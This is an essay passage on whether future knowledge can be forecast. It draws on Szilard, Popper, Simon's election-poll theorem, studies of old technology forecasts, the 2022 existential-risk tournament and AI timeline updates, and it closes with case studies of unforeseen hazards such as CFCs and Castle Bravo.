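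Szilard applied for a patent on 12 March 1934. The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* identifies neutrons and chain reactions as his key improvement on earlier work with protons. He persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret because he feared what others might do with the idea.

But he didn't know which element would work. According to a recollection recorded by Web of Stories, the method he had in mind, which used beryllium, was wrong because physicists did not yet know atomic weights very accurately. By December 1938 he had written to withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission. On 26 January 1939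 Szilard sent a telegram to reinstate the patent.

Other people could now see that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences* that he spent about a week in bed with a fever and could not contact the physicist Enrico Fermi. In the meantime, Fermi had also thought of a chain reaction and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the physicist Isidor Rabi asks Fermi about the idea on Szilard's behalf. Fermi replies "Nuts!" and explains that he means there is a remote possibility, which he then puts at 10 per cent. Rabi objects that 10 per cent is not remote for something that might kill them. It was still unclear whether a splitting uranium nucleus gives off enough neutrons to keep the reaction going, but experiments in Paris and New York that spring suggested that it does.

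Soddy and Wells had foreseen the function, and Szilard had worked out a mechanism more than four years before anyone knew of a reaction that could drive it. In 1934 he predicted that if some element released more neutrons than it absorbed, people could set off a chain reaction and perhaps build a bomb. He could use this conditional prediction to decide what to test and what to keep secret.

Szilard did not foresee when the bomb would come. He was ready to give up his patent on the chain reaction in the same month that two chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission. We remember him because he turned out to be right, so we can't judge from his case how often such foresight succeeds. But his case does show that someone can work out part of how a danger would arise before anyone makes the discovery it depends on.

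### Do climate forecasts differ in kind from forecasts of AI?

When nobody knows what the missing ideas are, forecasters often rely on a rate of progress. Max Daniel thought AI forecasters could do this much as climate forecasters do. Climate forecasters can extend current data to estimate when the earth would become uninhabitable if nobody intervened. AI forecasters can extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to estimate when a computer as powerful as a brain will cost a given sum. "As powerful as a brain" is a vague threshold, as is "uninhabitable". When Daniel wrote, nobody had observed human-level AI or six degrees of global warming, but people had already seen milder forms of both problems.

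Masrani replies that climate forecasts rest on laws, while AI forecasts rest only on trends. A law holds everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Climate scientists can use the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. A trend can stop at any time. If a child is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two, it doesn't follow that the child will be fifty feet tall at fifty.

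But physical laws aren't enough to forecast the temperature in 2100. We can use them to estimate roughly how much the earth will warm if the air contains a given amount of carbon dioxide, but the actual amount will depend on future batteries, solar cells, carbon capture and government policy. Daniel made this objection himself. Deutsch's story about the forecaster of 1900 also supports it, because the prediction that nuclear power would prevent global warming was a climate forecast, and it failed because of ideas nobody had foreseen.

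Masrani concedes much of this in an appendix. Drawing on Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, he describes climate predictions for eighty or a hundred years ahead as basically meaningless in many cases. He also quotes Silver on a 2008 survey in which 94 per cent of climate scientists agreed that climate change was happening but only 19 per cent thought that computer models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. Masrani defends the more modest claim that the greenhouse effect exists and that more greenhouse gas will mean more warming.

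The difference between laws and trends is real, then, but a single climate forecast can depend on both. Climate scientists therefore set out several possible paths for emissions and calculate the warming for each. Popper could have accepted these calculations as conditional predictions. But predicting which path the world will take means forecasting inventions and politics.

Masrani asks which laws play a similar part in forecasts of AI. Some do, such as the laws of transistor physics, but they limit the hardware and don't determine what people will be able to do with a given amount of computation. AI researchers also speak of "scaling laws", in which a model's errors decrease in a regular pattern as researchers use more computation to train it. In Popper's terms these are trends, because nobody has shown that they must continue beyond the range researchers have tried.

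Popper criticised historicists for treating trends as unconditional and being unable to imagine what would make a favourite trend disappear. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by stating the conditions on which a trend depends. A forecaster might say, for example, that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling as long as engineers can keep shrinking them and customers will pay for the factories. Anyone who relies on this forecast then knows what would be a reason to abandon it. Masrani has no objection to careful extrapolation of this sort, but he objects to extending a trend arbitrarily far into the future. He thinks *The Population Bomb* did this when it predicted famines in the 1970s without allowing for technological or social progress.

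Daniel's objection doesn't make forecasts of AI more reliable. If nobody can foresee the technology of 2100, that is mainly a reason to trust long-range climate forecasts less. But the objection does show that a forecast can depend on unknown inventions and still be a good reason to act, since Masrani doesn't think people should ignore climate change. Daniel was willing to agree that discussion of the climate is on firmer ground. He would call this a difference of degree, though the label matters little. For both AI and climate, one has to ask how much of a forecast follows from known laws and how much depends on ideas that nobody has had.

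### Are all predictions about people prophecies?

Brett Hall said in a Twitter exchange with Masrani that these predictions are all wrong. Masrani's argument shows that they can't all be, because reversing a wrong prediction gives a correct one. If he stops paying rent, for example, his landlord either will or will not get upset, so one of those two predictions must be right.

This is valid, but Hall can reply that some predictions about people come true, though nobody ever has a good explanation from which they follow. Someone who guesses coin tosses will be right about half the time but still not be making predictions in Deutsch's sense.

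Masrani also argues from Popper's view that explanation, prediction and testing have the same logical structure, and this argument is harder to avoid. In Masrani's example, the theory that a car's spark plugs are broken explains why the car won't start, and also predicts a clicking sound when the key is turned. If there is no click, the theory has failed a test. By the same reasoning, if nobody can predict what people will do, nobody can test an explanation of what they do or find out whether a policy was a mistake. Yet Deutsch endorses Popper's criterion that good political institutions make it easy to detect bad rulers and policies and to remove them without violence.

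Hall might answer that voters don't need to predict anything to see that prices have doubled. But to blame the government's policy, they need some idea of what would have happened without it. Masrani points out that this is a prediction too.

Deutsch doesn't seem to share Hall's view. He told Walker that according to our best explanations, human knowledge is already affecting the atmosphere and will affect it more in future, which is a prediction about people. He also praised the book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which appeared in about 1970 and answered "no". Critics called it arrogant, but Deutsch thinks that it gave explanatory arguments for why the Soviet system could not last, and he regards it as correct apart from being a few years out. (The Soviet Union survived until 1991.)

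This forecast was about the history of a whole society and gave a date, and new political ideas might have made it false. Deutsch can defend it only if a good explanation of a society's weaknesses is sometimes enough to support such a forecast, even though nobody knows what new ideas its members will have.

### Forecasts that people react to

A forecast can also defeat itself. The economist John Cochrane gives the example of bank runs in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). If people knew a bank run was coming tomorrow, they would withdraw their money today, and the forecast would be wrong. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers a machine that, like Rummens and Cuypers's contrary voter, makes every announced prediction false.

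Masrani answers that physicists have a similar problem. A tyre gauge, for example, lets out a little air and so changes the pressure it measures. He thinks statistics can deal with such disturbances whatever their cause. This works well for disturbances that vary at random, but a bank's customers may all react to a forecast in the same way.

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, found a better answer in a 1954 paper on election forecasts. Some voters may join the side that a poll shows to be winning, and others may rally to the side that is losing. Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a forecast that would still be right after everyone had reacted to it. Let *P* be the share of the vote that the pollster predicts for a candidate, and let *f*(*P*) be the share that the candidate gets once voters have seen the prediction. The forecast is correct if *f*(*P*) = *P*. Simon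 showed that at least one such forecast exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump:

1. If the pollster predicts 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, so *f*(*P*) − *P* is zero or positive.
2. If the pollster predicts 1, the result cannot be higher than the forecast, so *f*(*P*) − *P* is zero or negative.
3. As *P* goes from 0 to 1, this difference changes without any jumps, so it must equal zero somewhere along the way.

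Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if the pollster predicted a tie, and would lose two points for every ten points by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. Then *f*(*P*) = 0.60 − 0.2(*P* − 0.50). A forecast of 60 per cent would be wrong, because it would lead to a result of 58 per cent, but a forecast of 58.3 per cent would come true. The forecast of 100 students for a new profession came true in the same way.

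Simon's result does not apply to the contrary voter or to Ismael's machine, because their responses jump from one extreme to the other. There may also be more than one correct forecast. "There will be no run on this bank" and "there will be a run today" might each come true if enough people believed it, and a trusted forecaster would then help determine which one came true.

The pollster also has to know *f*, which a forecaster of technology may not. A respected forecast that a new battery will be ready in ten years might attract money and speed up the work. To find a date that allows for this reaction, the forecaster would have to know how quickly extra money produces results. Nobody knows this if the battery depends on an idea that nobody has had. Simon showed that a published forecast need not defeat itself, but he did not remove the difficulty of predicting future knowledge.

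People who warn of a disaster have a different aim from Simon's pollster, since they usually hope it won't happen. If they simply announce that it will, and others listen and prevent it, the forecast turns out false and they may look foolish. A conditional warning doesn't have this problem. Szilard's claim about an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs would have been just as true if governments had agreed never to build a bomb.

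## How accurate have forecasts of technology been?

If people could foresee nothing about future knowledge, their forecasts of new technology should come true no more often than guesses. Researchers who have checked old forecasts report success rates from 14 per cent to about 80 per cent. The rate depends on the kind of technology, how far ahead the forecasters looked and, to a surprising extent, how the researchers scored the forecasts.

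### Checking old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought would very probably arrive by 2000. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts that named a particular year with what happened, and allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's time span in either direction. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003, while one forecast in 1980 for 2000 could happen between 1994 and 2006. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 38 or 39 per cent of the forecasts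 for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. Since the rule already allows a bigger error in a longer forecast, the extra years alone would not fully explain the fall in accuracy.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, so adding a few years to every forecast would not have corrected the errors. Expert opinion best predicted whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods best predicted when.

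Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favorable result. They collected 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology for about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a military adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. A forecast counted as entirely true if somebody anywhere in the world had built the system and qualified it in tests, put it on sale or begun to use it, even as an experiment.

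This rule is much more lenient than the one Fye and colleagues used. If a weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020 had appeared in 2001, Kott and Perconti would have counted the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure because the weapon came much too early. A few successes were also nearly guaranteed because some forecasts contradicted each other. One said that aircraft would carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another said that no ground or air vehicle would have a laser weapon. The list contains a similar pair about electromagnetic guns.

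In other ways the scoring was harsh. Kott and Perconti published two years before the forecasts came due. They also removed the forecasters' reservations, which, in Popper's terms, turned conditional predictions into unconditional ones. If a forecaster wrote that a weapon might be available by 2020 provided certain research went well, they scored the claim that it would be available by then.

Their clearest finding was that accuracy varied with the kind of technology. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons for use against visible targets were the least accurate, at 0.50. Albright had found a similar gap in the list of 1967, where about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right. He suggested that people could already see in 1967 that electronics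 was steadily improving and getting cheaper. If so, forecasters do better when they can extend a trend than when they have to guess at a particular invention. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but they could not explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious".

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that they counted only technologies that somebody had forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1900 had listed ten improvements to steam engines and coal mines, and all ten had come about. The forecaster would have a perfect score despite having missed nuclear power. Popper's argument is about such omissions, so a high score on a list of forecasts is little evidence against it. The omissions may also matter most to a government that worries about new dangers. Kott and Perconti consider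 missing a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes, because an enemy may have the missed technology first.

### Did the forecasters beat chance?

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for a grant-making foundation, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts, partly because nobody knows how well random guesses would have done. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had avoided this problem in his studies of political forecasting by offering a fixed set of answers. If a country's borders can only expand, contract or stay the same, a random guess will be right one time in three. But there is no fixed set of possible inventions to guess from. Fye and colleagues did construct a baseline and concluded that forecasts for more than ten years ahead were worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by the baseline.

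He also found many old forecasts too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Few forecasters said how confident they were, either. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good record if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but a bad one if they were 90 per cent sure.

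One small study can be compared with chance, though it concerns mental health care more than technology. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right thirty years later. Somebody who tossed a coin for each prediction would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time.

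Even without a proper baseline, it is hard to believe that the military forecasters were only guessing. Most machines that people can describe will never exist, so someone who was only guessing would be very unlikely to list 81 systems and have most of them exist some twenty years later. But the forecasters of the 1990s knew what engineers were already working on. Kott and Perconti judged that at least 72 of the 81 forecasts pointed to fields in which researchers had made significant advances and were still investing. A follower of Popper can accept all this, because people can use existing knowledge to see where existing research is heading.

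That kind of knowledge should become less useful as the years pass, and the 14 per cent figure suggests it does. Tetlock also found that the accuracy of political and economic forecasts fell towards chance at about three to five years, although the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had first assumed. Few of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts had come due when he published.

### The tournament of 2022

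Most of these old forecasters had little reason to expect that anyone would check their work. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", people who had done very well in earlier contests on short-range questions.

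Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how the forecasting exercise worked. Participants first gave their own probabilities. They then discussed the questions in groups of similar participants, such as specialists with other specialists, and later in mixed groups. Finally, they saw what other groups had written. They could revise their forecasts after each stage.

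The institute offered prizes for accurate answers about 2024 and 2030. It could not wait until 2100 to reward people for the later questions, so it rewarded them for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. Those who were best at this tended to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. But Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts, so they may have already known one another's views.

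The two sides disagreed most about AI. The median specialist in AI gave a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction (defined in the tournament as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 6 per cent for the specialists and 1 per cent for the superforecasters.

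Most of the disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters was about what would follow from powerful AI, not whether anyone would build it. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or would change the world as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the specialists' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The specialists' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

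Four months of discussion changed few minds, although the institute paid people for being persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they would not face embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. As support, the researchers cite their finding that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

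The specialists may also have been unrepresentative of their fields. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and that about half of the specialists dropped out before the end. Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if people answered in odds instead of percentages.

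### How the near-term questions turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI systems would do in tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
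|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Their errors on the four questions were linked, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results. A forecaster who underestimated it was likely to get every question wrong.

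By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists expected 600,000, but the machines removed only about 10,000.

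The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. Even the median of everybody's forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did no better than the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, the result agrees with the studies of older forecasts, and people's own judgement seems to add less to a trend than they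 think.

### Forecasts of AI since 2025

AI forecasters have most closely followed the length of the tasks that models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this as a "time horizon". A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the programming tasks that would take a skilled person about an hour. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 up to that point.

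Small differences in the doubling time make large differences to the forecast. If models can do one-hour tasks today and the horizon doubles every 210 days, in three years they will do 37-hour tasks, or about a week's work. If it doubles every 135 days, they will do tasks of nearly 280 hours, or seven weeks' work. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a recent acceleration will last. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for a much bigger acceleration in 2025, which might have taken the horizon to eight hours by August. That acceleration did not happen, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

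The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", has changed its forecasts several times since publishing the scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. The group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

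By August the group had doubts about the time horizon itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any horizon would be enough. They preferred to look at how much AI speeds programmers up. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The group estimated how quickly this gain doubles and extended the trend, so programmers would next work 2 times as fast, then 3, then 5. The new method changed their dates only slightly.

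They made a much larger revision on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making progress in AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

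All of them now think that, unless people deliberately slow development, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would prefer it to a team of the best human AI researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

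METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The figure of 1.7 is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Applying the same exponent to METR's range gives about 1.2 to 2.4, and at the lower end there would be much less to explain.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new estimate into a date. When they extended recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out, most of the results fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also selected the possible futures from their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In these futures, the median date for AI that can replace the best researchers was February 2027.

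The last method relies on futures to which the model had given very low probability, and the model's failure to predict the acceleration is a reason to doubt what it implies about the following months. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. One of the simpler methods, which gave a date of July or September 2027, is a simplified version of the same model. The others mostly extend a trend directly, but they assume that researchers and AIs will keep finding improvements at the rate the trend implies. New ideas, or a lack of them, could make the actual rate faster or slower.

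The 2025 scenario has nevertheless held up better than many people expected. The group estimates that AI's contribution to the speed of research is now five months ahead of the story. This does not show that the month-by-month plot is right, and its most important events are still in the future. But anyone who dismissed the whole scenario because nobody can foresee research results would have missed something it got roughly right. The result is also awkward for the group, which had moved its dates back by years in the meantime.

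### Why a good short-range record is not enough

A forecaster's past success does not tell us whose estimate is better in such disagreements. Ted Sanders finished 15th out of roughly 10,000 people in a technology forecasting contest and won about $4,200 in the 2022 tournament. He and Allyn-Feuer also gave the 0.4 per cent estimate for transformative AGI by 2043. The event they were forecasting was more demanding than the AI Futures Project's, since it also required cheap robots and enormous production of chips. Even so, a person who accepts the project's odds for 2028 could hardly think 0.4 per cent reasonable for 2043.

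The tournament's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

Short-range contests also reward predicting that nothing will change, a habit that is useless for foreseeing something unprecedented. From 1900 onwards, somebody could have predicted every January that nobody would achieve a nuclear chain reaction that year. They would have been right 42 times in a row and then wrong in 1942, when Fermi's team succeeded in Chicago. The rule that nothing will change did well in the tournament for much the same reason.

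More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the specialists at 9 per cent. The answers to such questions may show which group better understands the pace of AI, but not which was right about extinction. Even in 2100 there will be very little evidence about that. Suppose someone now thinks the specialists' estimate of 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are equally likely to be correct. If humanity survives the century, that person should favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 50.7 to 49.3, because survival was very likely under both.

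## Is what is unknown also unknowable, or dangerous?

The forecasters of 2022 could argue about extinction by AI because somebody had already described how it might happen. Nobody could have asked them about a danger that no one had thought of. People who write about such dangers often treat what is unknown as if it were also unknowable and dangerous. Worried people conclude that a technology may destroy us because we don't know what it will do, while more relaxed people conclude that there is no point in looking for dangers because nobody can foresee them.

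Something is unknown if nobody has found it out. It is unknowable in advance if nobody could have found it out before a certain time by any method. It is dangerous if it can cause serious harm, whether or not anyone is aware of this. Whatever is unknowable at a given time is also unknown then, but none of the three properties otherwise implies another. For example, smallpox was dangerous, and everybody knew it. The table gives some other combinations.

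| What people did not know | Could they have found out in time? | Was it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| In 1960, what chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer | Probably | Yes |
| In 1800, the same thing | No, nobody had discovered ozone | Yes, once people made them |
| In 1942, whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the air | Yes, by calculation | No |
| In 1954, how one kind of lithium behaves in a hydrogen bomb | Yes, by experiment | Yes |
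| In 1800, how a transistor works | No, nobody had discovered the electron | No |

A claim that something is unknowable must therefore always specify the date at which it applies. Such a claim is also hard to establish, because one has to show that the answer depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Deutsch told Walker that we cannot even know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect.

### Kinds of not knowing

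The American economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He called it risk when people can work out the odds and uncertainty when they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who starts a new kind of business has no such experience to rely on. Knight thought uncertainty explained profit, since competition would remove any special reward for bearing a risk that everybody can calculate.

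Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, applies a distinction of this kind to AI. She argues that risk management assumes knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI, and that it cannot prevent harms that nobody can know about beforehand. The second claim is true of harms that are unknowable. But an outcome can be uncertain simply because nobody has run the tests, and the distinction between risk and uncertainty does not separate such outcomes from unknowable ones.

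In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, made another pair of terms famous when a reporter asked him about Iraq and weapons of mass destruction. Known unknowns are the things we know we don't know, and unknown unknowns are the things we don't know we don't know. The difference is whether anyone can state the question. Physicists in 1942 could try to work out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air because they knew to ask, whereas a refrigerator engineer in 1935 didn't know to ask about the ozone layer.

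Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, uses a grid to combine how well people understand what might happen with how well they understand the odds.

| | Odds well understood | Odds poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes well understood** | Risk: the champagne maker's bottles | Uncertainty: a flood on a river with no records |
| **Outcomes unclear or disputed** | Ambiguity: a modified crop that will certainly spread, though people disagree about whether this is harmful | Ignorance: refrigerants in 1935 |

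Stirling's main addition to Knight is ambiguity, in which people disagree about what counts as harm. Better estimates of the odds will not settle such disagreements. Stirling argues that each kind of incomplete knowledge needs its own methods, and that conventional risk assessment suits only risk in Knight's sense, where the odds are known. For ignorance he recommends monitoring, flexibility and a preference for reversible decisions.

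All these schemes classify what people know at a given moment. They don't show whether more work would have reduced the ignorance, or whether there was any danger.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts made the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) in 1891. According to Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, Swarts saw no commercial use for the new compounds because they reacted with so little. Thomas Midgley of General Motors saw a use for them in refrigerators, which at the time contained substances such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide that could poison people or start fires if they leaked. CFCs did not have these dangers. Production of the two main CFCs rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974, by which time people also used them in spray cans and foam rubber.

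In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica with a detector he had invented, which could find a few CFC molecules in a trillion. A panel of experts had refused to fund the trip because they thought such a measurement was impossible. Lovelock found CFCs all the way south. He wanted to use them to trace how air moves between the hemispheres, and nobody imagined that they were a threat.

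Sherwood Rowland, a chemist in California, read Lovelock's results and suggested to a new colleague, Mario Molina, that they find out what eventually happens to the gas. They reasoned as follows:

1. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they last for 40 to 150 years.
2. They slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
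3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The product meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine can then destroy more ozone.

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm most life on land. Midgley's chemists had been right that CFCs would not burn or poison anyone, but the inertness that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

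Molina and Rowland finished the work in four months because other scientists had already published all the data they needed. The harm was therefore unknown in 1973 but not unknowable. It is less clear how much earlier somebody could have found it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of such cases, grants that some harms could not have been foreseen. According to a University at Albany timeline, David Bates and Marcel Nicolet proposed in 1950 that substances containing hydrogen could destroy ozone catalytically, which means without getting used up. After that, a chemist who asked where all the CFCs were going could probably have worked out most of the answer. The CFC market began to expand rapidly in the late 1950s, so an answer then would have been very valuable.

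Part of the danger remained unknown even after 1974. Molina and Rowland had not predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, which Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985. The hole forms because reactions on icy clouds make the chlorine far more destructive. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low values. But according to RealClimate, the software flagged every reading below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead), and nobody had seen one below 200 before 1983.

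### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The fusion would release more heat and cause more fusion, and the fire might spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument fully in a report of 1946, the year after the first test. A fire of this kind can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. They assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than seemed likely, and found that the losses were still greater at every temperature. At the closest point the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could produce that temperature, and they expected a further effect to increase the losses.

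*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) still counts the first atomic test as an existential risk. Bostrom distinguishes objective risk from subjective risk, which depends on the knowledge available at the time, and says we have to base decisions on subjective risk. This explains why the physicists were right to do the calculation. But it also means that failing to rule out a disaster is enough to create a risk, which nearly equates "unknown" with "dangerous". It seems clearer to say that the physicists had a good reason to be careful, although the atmosphere was never in danger.

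The error went the other way on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached about 15 million. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which turns partly into tritium when neutrons hit it, and tritium fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute very little. But fast neutrons break lithium-7 apart too, producing tritium and another neutron, so the bomb had much more usable fuel than they thought. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September.

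Avoiding this mistake required no new theory, since an experiment with sufficiently fast neutrons would have revealed the reaction. In Stirling's terms, the designers thought they were dealing with risk, because they had a best estimate of the yield, but they were in ignorance. People can be wrong about which kind of incomplete knowledge they have, so they may choose the wrong method if they base the choice on that judgment.

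Castle Bravo is also a reason to be wary of calculations that find no danger, since they can leave out the process that matters. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had reduced this problem by exaggerating how readily nitrogen reacts, so they could be wrong about the details and still be right that the fire would go out. The bomb's designers had no such protection against a reaction they had left out.

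### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce such a bacterium from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but biologists might someday build one.

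Mirror life seemed fairly harmless for a long time. The geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had presented it as a contained system that would not affect other organisms, as Lean, Vincent and colleagues recall in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026). There were warnings as early as 1992, according to Ireland in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). But no one carried out a thorough risk assessment until 2024, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

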